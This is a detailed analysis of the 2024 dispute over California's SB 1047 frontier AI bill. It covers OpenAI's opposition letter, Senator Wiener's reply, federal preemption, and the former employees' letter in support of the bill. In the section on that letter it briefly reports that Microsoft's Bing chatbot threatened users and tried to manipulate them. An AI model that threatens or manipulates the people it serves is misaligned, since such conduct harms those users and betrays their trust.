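The two men agreed in principle that federal rules would be better. Wiener wrote that "ideally Congress would handle this", as he had said before, but Congress had not acted and he was sceptical that it would. They disagreed about what a state should do in the meantime.

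Kwon answered that federal progress was already under way. He cited White House actions and a set of bills in Congress, neither of which amounted to a safety law for frontier models.

He introduced the bills by writing that lawmakers had presented a series of measures "to regulate frontier AI models". He then gave three examples that OpenAI had endorsed, and described each one:

- the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute;
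- the CREATE AI Act would widen access to the computing and other resources that AI research needs;
- the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers and teach students about AI tools.

By Kwon's account, none of the three federal bills would have placed a safety duty on developers. The Future of AI Innovation Act came closest, because a permanent institute with experience testing models could later have supported regulation, though that would have required another law. Kwon's letter named no federal rules that would replace SB 1047.

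Kwon confused two White House measures at one point in the letter. In the section on national security, he correctly wrote that the White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023 and then issued an executive order. A page later he wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the order, and that it "included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign executive orders, and OpenAI had signed the commitments more than three months before President Biden issued the order.

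The commitments were voluntary promises, whereas the order was an instruction from the president to federal agencies and included the reporting rule for the largest training runs. By treating the order as a set of commitments, Kwon left out the federal measure that most resembled regulation and made the voluntary promises sound more official than they were. Even the order was a weaker basis than a statute, since a president can revoke a predecessor's orders without Congress.

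Wiener cited California's 2018 consumer privacy law as a precedent. He wrote that, under OpenAI's reasoning, the state would never have passed it and Californians would have had "no protection whatsoever for their data". The last part is an exaggeration, as federal law already protected some medical and financial records and California's constitution contains a right to privacy. But his broader point was sound, because Congress had debated a general privacy law for years and still had not passed one by 2024.

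The privacy example also supports OpenAI's case, though Kwon did not use it. By then, more than a dozen other states had passed general privacy laws that differed in scope and in the rights they gave consumers, which is what companies mean by a patchwork. Whether the example favors Wiener or Kwon depends on whether the protection these laws provide outweighs the problems caused by their differences. It is also of little use for judging CBRN risks, because misuse of personal data rarely involves classified knowledge.

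Some supporters of the bill agreed with OpenAI that a federal law would be ideal. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, who called the point "one of the best real criticisms" of the bill in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. He still wanted California to pass the bill because he did not expect Congress to do anything similar soon, whoever won the presidential election that November. He wrote that he would be happy if Congress proved him wrong by passing a similar law that replaced California's.

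The case for waiting seems to have depended on a forecast about Congress, and on how much harm might occur before Congress acted. Kwon made no forecast. He wrote that OpenAI would keep working with federal officials towards clear policies, but he gave no date and did not describe the law he hoped for. Wiener's doubt that Congress would act was a forecast, and he supported it only with Congress's record on privacy. He still preferred a national standard after SB 1047. In February 2026, he said that his later state law, SB 53, would make a good one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

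### China, allies and global standards

Kwon also connected federal rules to foreign policy. He noted that the Biden administration had joined the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. He wrote that SB 1047 "comes at a time when" this work was in progress, which implies that a state law might disrupt it, but he gave no reason why it would. None of the three imposed binding rules on American companies, and the bill's main requirements, to test models for severe dangers and manage the risks, were in line with what the governments had endorsed.

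Wiener did not mention the agreement from Seoul that bore most directly on SB 1047, in which OpenAI had promised to withhold any model whose risks it could not keep within limits it had set. He could easily have presented a state law requiring something similar as support for that promise.

Kwon also argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China and promote democratic values abroad. He cited a *Washington Post* article from the previous month by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which suggested sharing AI technology with allies and the developing world. The citation explains OpenAI's view but adds no evidence for it. The argument also supports federal rules in general without showing that a California law would do harm, since Congress could still have passed the framework Kwon wanted if SB 1047 had taken effect.

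Kwon's point about open-source models did bear on the bill. He wrote that the balance between open-source and closed-source models involved trade-offs connected with investment rules and export controls, which the federal government should manage. SB 1047 contained no export or investment rules, but it could forbid the release of a dangerous model, and for a model with open weights, a ban would affect users worldwide. If Washington had decided that American open models should spread abroad to compete with Chinese ones, a California court might have blocked the release of one of them. State safety law and federal strategy would have overlapped in this way only for a model dangerous enough to fail the bill's test, and a federal government probably would not want such a model to spread.

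### The telephone and the internet

Near the end of the letter, Kwon compared AI with the telephone and the internet. He wrote that Washington, rather than the states, "primarily" regulates both of them and that it should do the same for AI.

A field can be regulated "primarily" at the federal level and still have a good deal of state regulation. The Communications Act of 1934 created the federal telephone regulator but left states authority over telephone service within their borders, and state utility commissions supervised local rates and service for decades. For the internet, California's privacy law was already an exception, and so was the state's 2018 net neutrality law, which restricts how internet providers can treat different kinds of traffic. Wiener wrote the net neutrality law but did not mention it in his reply, although it was an even closer parallel than privacy.

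The federal government took the lead in regulating telephones when Congress passed a statute and created an agency with the power to make binding rules. Altman had asked for something similar for AI in 2023. Kwon did not repeat that request, though his comparison would have strongly supported it. The comparison also does not show what states should do until Congress passes such a statute.

### What Kwon left to the states

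Kwon wrote that states could still develop "targeted AI policies" on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and could help build data centres and power plants that would bring growth and jobs. He said OpenAI was ready to work with lawmakers in California and elsewhere on laws of this kind.

This division follows from the argument about national security, since a state agency can investigate whether hiring software disadvantages older applicants without involving an intelligence agency. But it does not follow from the argument about a patchwork of state laws, because fifty different laws on hiring bias would burden a nationwide employer or software company just as Kwon said fifty frontier laws would burden OpenAI. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the sort of state policy he seemed to welcome, was already part of the patchwork.

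Kwon's two main arguments differ in how much state regulation they would rule out. The objection to a patchwork of state laws would rule out most state regulation of AI, including the kinds he accepted. The national security objection covers only dangers about which federal agencies know something that a state cannot, so it matters how the bill treated those agencies.

### How the bill deferred to federal law

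SB 1047 contained several provisions that gave way to federal law or tied the state to federal guidance. The text from the California Legislature includes three of them in the part that applied to developers:

- section 22609 stated that the law did not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law";
- section 22603(j) lifted the safety duties where they would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal body;
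- section 22603(i) required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST, along with industry best practice and the state's own guidance.

A fourth provision required the state's Government Operations Agency to make its rules for auditors and its safety guidance consistent, at a minimum, with the guidance of those same two federal bodies.

All four provisions were in print when Kwon wrote, since the one later amendment changed only the Board's membership. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* mentions the duty to consider outside guidance but omits the contract exemption and the preemption clause, so anyone who relied on it would have missed them. Neither Kwon's letter nor Wiener's reply discussed any of the four, though they would have been useful to Wiener.

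SB 1047's preemption clause changed little in law, because a valid federal law would have prevailed without it. It did make clear that California was not trying to keep its rules against a federal statute. Congress could have replaced SB 1047 whenever it agreed on something better, and the words "to the extent" meant that only the conflicting parts would have been displaced. The clause would probably also have resolved conflicts over classified information. If federal law had forbidden a developer to show California's Attorney General the results of testing its model for nuclear weapons risks, the federal ban would have prevailed over the state's demand. But the clause could not have resolved differences between state laws.

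The bill's exemption for federal contracts was narrow. A developer that built a model for the Defense Department could ignore a safety duty only if the duty strictly conflicted with the contract, so extra cost or inconvenience would not have been enough. The exemption covered only work under the contract, so if the developer later sold the same model to the public, all of the bill's duties would have applied to that release. This seems sensible, since the government's own use raised the national security questions and the commercial release raised the risk to Californians. A company might still have complained about having to follow two sets of rules for one model.

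Developers would only have had to consider federal guidance, so one could have read NIST's recommendations and chosen another approach if it had good reasons. In a lawsuit, though, a company that had followed the guidance closely would have found it easier to show reasonable care. The state agency would have faced a firmer requirement. Its auditing rules could not have contradicted the federal specialists Kwon wanted in charge, which answers much of his point about expertise.

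The phrase "at a minimum" let the state go further than the federal bodies did, so OpenAI could still have feared stricter auditing rules from California. The arrangement also depended on the federal bodies producing useful guidance. The US AI Safety Institute was new, as Kwon himself noted when he endorsed the bill that would have given it congressional backing. His letter and Wiener's bill thus relied on the same institute. If it had become the authority that OpenAI hoped for, California's rules would have had to stay consistent with its guidance. A weaker institute would also have weakened Kwon's preferred alternative to SB 1047.

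### Did OpenAI criticise any provision?

Wiener opened his reply by saying that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". Read literally, this is wrong. Kwon complained about "provisions with significant national security implications" and identified both the enforcement powers of the Attorney General and other state agencies and the creation of the Board of Frontier Models. Removing these would have changed the bill considerably, in part because hardly anyone could have enforced it without the Attorney General.

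Wiener was right about the rest of the bill, since Kwon did not object to any duty it placed on developers. He mentioned the safety and security protocols only to explain how the bill dealt with CBRN risks. He did not dispute the tests, the shutdown capability, the audits, the 72-hour deadline, the whistleblower rules, the standard of reasonable care, the thresholds or the size of the penalties. These were the parts of the bill that would have cost OpenAI money, and the company's staff had been discussing the bill with Wiener's office for months. If any of these parts had been unworkable, a letter of opposition sent to every member of the Assembly a week before the vote was the obvious place to say so.

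Wiener wrote that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that the core provisions on testing and shutdown were reasonable and possible to implement, but the lack of specific criticism in the letter is poor evidence of agreement. Kwon supported only the intent behind "some" of the provisions, and he claimed that the bill as a whole would slow innovation, which it could hardly do if its duties were harmless. A company that thinks regulation should be federal has little reason to help improve a state bill by criticising its details, and may prefer one simple message to a list of complaints.

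Wiener had better evidence in OpenAI's own promises, pointing out that the company had repeatedly committed to perform safety evaluations of the kind the bill required. The White House and Seoul commitments do include testing before release, but they don't mention a full shutdown. On that provision, his only evidence was that the letter didn't address it.

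## The letter's warning that companies would leave California

Kwon's other main argument against SB 1047 was that it would threaten California's growth, slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" for better opportunities elsewhere. He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate in other jurisdictions or not release models in California.

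People soon merged several different predictions into the single claim that companies would leave California. Brice (2024) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that OpenAI expected companies to leave if the bill passed, and Wiener described the letter in the same way. But Kwon predicted only that people would move, while Lofgren predicted that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. Any of these could happen without the others. A company can reincorporate in another state without moving its engineers, and it can build a model in San Francisco without offering it to Californians.

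Kwon wrote that OpenAI, as a San Francisco company, shared other people's concerns, but he did not write that OpenAI would leave California or withhold a model.

### The letters from Congress

House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, sent to Wiener on 7 August. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but wanted the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. She thought developers would stop releasing open-source models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. She also objected to the shutdown duty, which she called a "kill switch", arguing that no entrepreneur would want to build a product on a model that the model's developer could turn off at any time.

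Her point about shutdown was weak, because the duty would not have affected a business running its own copy of an open model. A business that used a closed model through the developer's servers already depended on the developer to keep those servers running. Her point about open-source models was stronger. A developer that published a model's weights would still have had to take reasonable care against critical harms from modified copies, and it could not have recalled the weights if it later found a danger.

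Lofgren supported her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models with one example. She wrote that the warning was "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. Kwon quoted the warning but left out the example.

On 15 August eight of California's 52 members of the House, including Lofgren, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* story reprinted as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They repeated Lofgren's sentence about incorporation and withheld models almost word for word. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode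 Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, quoted that sentence back to them and called it "entirely unsubstantiated by the history of Silicon Valley".

Kwon cited both letters, but they contained only one prediction that companies would leave, made by Lofgren, so the second letter added political weight but no evidence. He also wrote as though Nancy Pelosi had joined the appeal for a veto. She had not signed the letter to Newsom, and published her own objections a day later in her office's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

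Lofgren wrote again on 19 August, after Wiener had amended the bill, this time with Representative Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments were "great improvements", but they still opposed the bill and now worried that much of the open-source ecosystem would move to another jurisdiction. Kwon quoted only the older letter. This did not misrepresent Lofgren, because she was still concerned about the state's economy, but his readers would not have learned that she thought the bill had improved.

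Others in the industry had made similar forecasts. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), the National Venture Capital Association predicted that the compliance burden on small teams would encourage developers to relocate to other states or countries. It added that California had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so even a slight migration of AI start-ups could reduce the state's revenue. These passages do not estimate how many companies or people would leave.

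### Wiener's reply, and the words of the bill

Scott Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument" that made no sense, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters.

Wiener had argued all summer that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill. Y Combinator, Altman's former firm, had written that non-Californian companies would be free of the bill's burden "as written", creating a huge incentive to move. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener replied that the bill would work "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". He told Lofgren much the same on 11 August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). A developer could avoid the duties only by doing no business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

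SB 1047 defined a developer as a "person" that trains a covered model, or that fine-tunes one above the thresholds, and defined a person as almost any individual, company or nongovernmental organisation. Neither definition mentioned California or doing business there, and a developer's duties did not depend on where it trained or released the model.

The drafters could easily have included such a test. California's privacy law applies to companies that do business in the state and meet certain other conditions. A 2023 climate disclosure bill similarly covered companies that did business in California and had annual revenues above $500 million, according to The National Law Review's *California Greenhouse Gas Emissions Bill Advances Despite Substantial Opposition*.

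Read literally, SB 1047 reached further than Wiener claimed, and would have covered a laboratory in London that had never dealt with a Californian. The state could not have enforced it that widely, because California courts can hear a case against a company only if the company has a sufficient connection with the state. They also presume that a state law does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Wiener's rule therefore probably described fairly how the bill would have worked in practice, but it came from these general legal limits. Y Combinator was wrong that the text exempted companies outside California.

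The missing words could still have mattered for a company that moved. If a developer had trained its models in Texas and sold them in California, the ban on releasing a dangerous model would almost certainly have applied to its sales to Californians. But the company could have argued that the duties before training, such as protecting the model against theft, concerned conduct in Texas. It might have lost, especially as courts were to interpret the bill "liberally", but an explicit test would have made that argument harder.

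Such a company could also have challenged the law under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with other states. By 2024 such a challenge was harder to win than it had once seemed. According to *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, a law review article, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a broad reading of the doctrine's limits on out-of-state effects in the 2023 *National Pork* decision. That case concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, including pigs raised in other states. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, says it is widely accepted that a company operating in several states must bear the cost of learning and obeying their laws.

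A later ruling also favoured Wiener's view. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed a claim that California's climate disclosure rules reached too far beyond the state. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, the judge found that one of the laws placed the same reporting duties on companies doing business in California whether or not they were based there. But SB 1047 might have faced a more serious challenge, because a ban on releasing a product is a heavier burden than a duty to disclose information.

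*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, would impose costs far beyond the state that greatly outweigh the local benefits. In his July letter, Wiener had accused the firm of claiming that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. The two complaints concern different bills, but they are hard to reconcile, because the further a state's law reaches beyond its borders, the less a company gains by leaving.

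### What the reply left unanswered

Wiener's reply was a good answer to the prediction that companies would incorporate elsewhere. Reincorporating in another state would not have freed a company from any of the bill's duties, and California would have lost little, since many of its technology companies, including OpenAI, were already incorporated in Delaware. Lofgren may have meant that companies would move their headquarters, in which case the state would have lost jobs and taxes, but a company that moved and kept its Californian customers would still have had to comply.

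Wiener's reply dealt less fully with OpenAI's own prediction, which was that people would leave. The bill's main duties fell on companies, so engineers had no legal reason to move. Kwon seems to have been arguing that slower innovation would leave fewer good opportunities in California. Wiener's point weakens this argument too, because a rival in Texas with Californian customers would have faced much the same rules and would have had no obvious advantage in hiring. But regulation could still have slowed the whole field in the United States and led some engineers to go abroad, and some founders could have left because they disliked the state's politics.

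Founders of small companies had even less direct reason to leave California, since their models would have fallen below the bill's cost thresholds. The NVCA's concern for small, resource-constrained teams therefore makes sense mainly as a claim about indirect effects. For example, if Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its best models, start-ups that built on them would have lost a valuable resource, but moving to Austin would not have helped because the weights would have been unavailable there too.

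Wiener's answer did not rule out companies withholding models from California. A company that had to comply because it did business in the state could avoid complying by no longer doing business there. Wiener and Gandhi thought the market was too large for any sensible company to give up, but a company might have weighed the costs differently for one model whose release it could delay.

Not every developer could have avoided the bill by withholding its models from California. OpenAI had its offices and staff in San Francisco, so it would have had to move as well as stop serving Californians. If Mistral, a French developer, had trained a covered model, it could have stayed outside the bill's practical reach by not serving Californians. A company releasing open weights could not have withheld them from one state, because people anywhere can copy them. Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that models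 released in other states would reach California through the internet.

Withholding a model could also have been the right result, since both the bill and OpenAI's Seoul promise ruled out releasing one that was too dangerous. Lofgren's warning was a real objection only if compliance expenses or fear of lawsuits would have led companies to withhold models that were safe enough to release.

### California's privacy law as a precedent

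Wiener replied that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law, "with that fear never materializing". He did not name anyone who had predicted departures, and the law's critics had other complaints too. *Coalition CCPA Regulatory Comment* (2019) argued that the law threatened to stifle innovation and free speech, and that it was unconstitutional because it regulated conduct wholly outside California. The last complaint is nearly the opposite of a warning that companies could escape the law by leaving.

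California's technology industry remained strong after the state's privacy law took effect in 2020. In September 2024 the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). This is good evidence against a mass exodus, but it does not show how many companies would have been there without the law. The count also covers only AI companies, many of which were founded or grew quickly because of a boom unrelated to privacy rules.

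A better test would compare the rates at which affected and unaffected companies moved before and after the law, in California and in similar states. Neither Kwon nor Wiener cited such a study. The effect of frontier AI rules in particular could be tested only after a state passed some, as California did in September 2025 with SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Gandhi relied instead on AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies and Silicon Valley. Saxenian thought that reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden would not drive the industry away, and that balanced rules would strengthen California's advantage. Her forecast depended on the burden being small, which the bill's opponents disputed.

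Tesla offered a more mixed precedent. It moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, after its chief executive, Elon Musk, quarrelled with local officials over pandemic closures. But it kept its large factory in Fremont and announced a new engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023, so not all of its engineering left the state.

### Europe as a precedent

Saunders and Kokotajlo, the former employees, called the fears of a mass exodus "contrived". In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they wrote that OpenAI had "said the same thing about the EU AI Act, but it didn't happen".

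Altman said in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the bloc's AI Act. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and in September 2023 it announced an office in Dublin. Because Altman withdrew that warning so quickly, it is fair to discount similar ones from OpenAI.

Altman's warning was not quite "the same thing", though. He had talked about ending OpenAI's service in Europe, which is closer to Lofgren's prediction about withheld models than to Kwon's about engineers and entrepreneurs. His warning was also conditional and concerned a draft, which lawmakers changed before adopting it. OpenAI had not left when Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote, but it had not yet had to comply with the rules that worried Altman. The Act had been in force for only three weeks, and its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year.

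Companies had meanwhile delayed or withheld some AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy concerns. In June 2024 Apple announced it would hold back its new AI features from the EU that year, citing the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. Meta's decision on its multimodal models came a month later. These cases support Lofgren's prediction more than the former employees acknowledged in their letter. They also weaken Wiener's argument that California was too big a market to abandon, because the EU's economy is more than four times as large as California's.

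The European rules behind these decisions differed from SB 1047, however. Google's dispute was about privacy and Apple's was about competition law. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main difficulty was uncertainty over whether data protection law allowed it to train models on Europeans' public posts. SB 1047 contained no rules on personal data or on competition between platforms. It mainly required safety tests that the largest developers had already promised to carry out, so they would probably have had less reason to withhold a model from California than Meta had to withhold one from Europe. A developer of open models might still have hesitated, because it would have had to take care to guard against misuse by people it could not control.

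## The former employees' letter and OpenAI's response

On 22 August 2024, the day after Kwon's letter, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature in support of SB 1047. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* they argued that OpenAI had given the public no reason for confidence in its safety work and that its complaints about the bill "don't seem in good faith".

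### Why they left

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, where he worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and left in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), prepared for a Senate hearing that September, he explained that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI".

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. Roose (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 percent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. Many researchers thought such fears overblown. In 2023 Kokotajlo urged Altman to "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed, and Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

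When the two men left OpenAI, they faced its standard exit agreement, which barred departing employees from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the news site Vox, which made the terms public in May 2024. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed broke it. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, wrote that he had signed only to keep his equity, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

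Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any company document and he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then obtained a letter, signed by Jason Kwon among others, that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release of claims to keep vested equity. OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its paperwork and said it would release former employees from the ban.

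In June 2024 Saunders, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets;
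- not retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

Their campaign influenced SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis of the bill with a passage from the open letter, and the committee's recommendation led to wider whistleblower protections, as The Markup reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add them because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. In August, the two men were defending a bill that included protections they had helped bring about.

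The bill still gave employees less protection than the open letter had asked companies to provide. It protected people who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, but not those who went to the press, so it would not have covered Kokotajlo's interviews with the *New York Times*. In August he and Saunders described this limit as a strength of the bill, part of a "careful balance" that protected intellectual property.

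### The incidents they listed

Saunders and Kokotajlo backed their account of OpenAI's record mostly with links to press reports. They began with the exit agreements, about which OpenAI had already conceded the main facts. They did not mention that the company had since cancelled the clauses.

The former employees wrote that GPT-4 went into use in India too early, "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". This allegation came from Kokotajlo himself, who had told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner, quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the approval of the "deployment safety board", which the two companies ran jointly to review models before release.

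Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but he reversed himself after the article came out. Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4, he said, and the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. The reversal is easy to miss because the NZ Herald reprinted the early version of the article, which has only the denial, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* relied on the denial when it told readers they would find no jaw-dropping allegations.

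Microsoft's admission makes this one of the best-supported items on the list, but the August letter worded it loosely, because Microsoft ran the test and the procedure it skipped belonged to both companies. It is also unclear how settled that procedure was. Microsoft wrote that the companies established the board's processes in 2021, while Shaw said that a "predecessor" to the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. A more serious point against OpenAI is Kokotajlo's claim that the board, once it learned of the tests, did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

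Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would either have prevented the India test, which he said reached a few thousand users, or have led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful. Wiener had presented the bill as a law for models more powerful than any that existed in early 2024, so GPT-4 would have fallen below its thresholds. The whistleblower protections covered smaller models only if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a search engine giving strange answers would hardly have qualified. The episode is better evidence that companies skip their own procedures than that the bill would have stopped them.

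The two men also wrote that OpenAI had supplied technology for Bing's chatbot, "which then threatened and attempted to manipulate users". According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told Roose in February 2023 that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. *Time* magazine reported threats against other users that month.

OpenAI's share of the blame is harder to judge, because Bing was Microsoft's product. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly with GPT-4 in Bing and that Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. Saunders and Kokotajlo left out this account, which makes OpenAI look more careful than their letter suggested but less able to control what a partner did with its model.

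The former employees wrote that OpenAI had claimed "strict internal security controls" despite a major breach. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

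The quoted phrase came from Altman's written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, a month after that staff meeting. He was describing the company's protections to legislators who did not know about the breach. Whether the breach was "major" is a matter of judgment, since no model was stolen. In September, Saunders told senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT and was still working to improve it.

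SB 1047 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach, because the hacker took no model weights and the breach did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm.

The letter's least secure claim is that OpenAI "fired a colleague in part for raising concerns about security practices". The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said that the company's stated reason was a leak of other information and that the real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI fired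 him for allegedly leaking to journalists. Saunders and Kokotajlo stated their claim as fact and did not mention that OpenAI denied it.

They ended the list with the departure of prominent safety researchers, and quoted Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team and complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Four days later, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, and some people leave jobs for ordinary ones. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. It had also just added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

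Saunders and Kokotajlo acknowledged that none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe. They said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, not because company procedures could handle one. The incidents cannot prove this, since they don't show how OpenAI would behave if it knew that a model was dangerous. But they show that commercial pressure and secrecy had sometimes overridden the company's stated rules, which matters to whether its promises were enough without a law.

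### What the bill added to the promises

The letter's second half responded to Kwon's arguments. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts he had cited "woefully inadequate" because those efforts did not protect whistleblowers or prevent a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. None of the three bills Kwon had named would have done either.

The former employees overstated the case when they wrote that Congress had "explicitly said" it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. They linked to a news report about one member, Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader. His view was a real obstacle because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the House floor, but the Senate and the next Congress might have disagreed with him.

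They then argued that AI developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in the White House and Seoul commitments, and that the main difference was accountability. The table compares the bill's main duties with those commitments.

| Duty under SB 1047 | What OpenAI had already promised | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | The same, at the White House and in Seoul | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
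| Write and publish a safety plan | The same, in Seoul | The Attorney General could demand the full text and sue |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | The same, in Seoul, by limits OpenAI set for itself | A legal test of "unreasonable risk" that a court could apply |
| Protect model weights from theft | The same, at the White House, for unreleased weights | A legal duty that began before training |
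| Hire an outside auditor every year | Outside testing of models, but no audit of the company's compliance | A new duty, with published reports |
| Be able to shut a model down fully | Nothing | A new duty |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | General sharing of information about risks | A new duty with a deadline |
| Protect whistleblowers | Nothing | New rights that an employee could enforce in court |
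| Pay for harm caused by a breach | Nothing | Penalties and uncapped damages |

"Largely agreed" is fair for the first four rows, which were the core of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, confirms that the promised tests covered biological and cyber dangers. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly in July that the bill's safety and security protocols were "broadly similar in spirit" to frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted voluntarily. The other five rows contain obligations that nobody had promised, including the whistleblower protections that Saunders and Kokotajlo cared about most, so accountability was not the only difference.

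Legal force would have mattered most for OpenAI's promises when the company was judging its own work. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said that companies had "a duty" to make sure products were safe before releasing them, but OpenAI alone decided how much testing that duty involved. In 2024 it squeezed the evaluations of a new model, GPT-4o, into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. TechYes reports that a spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", while another representative admitted that the timeline had been compressed. If a model large enough for the bill to cover had later contributed to a disaster, a court could have asked whether a week of testing was reasonable.

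Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted that the bill had less force when nothing went wrong. They wrote of "a possibility for consequences" if a company misled the public and harm or imminent danger followed.

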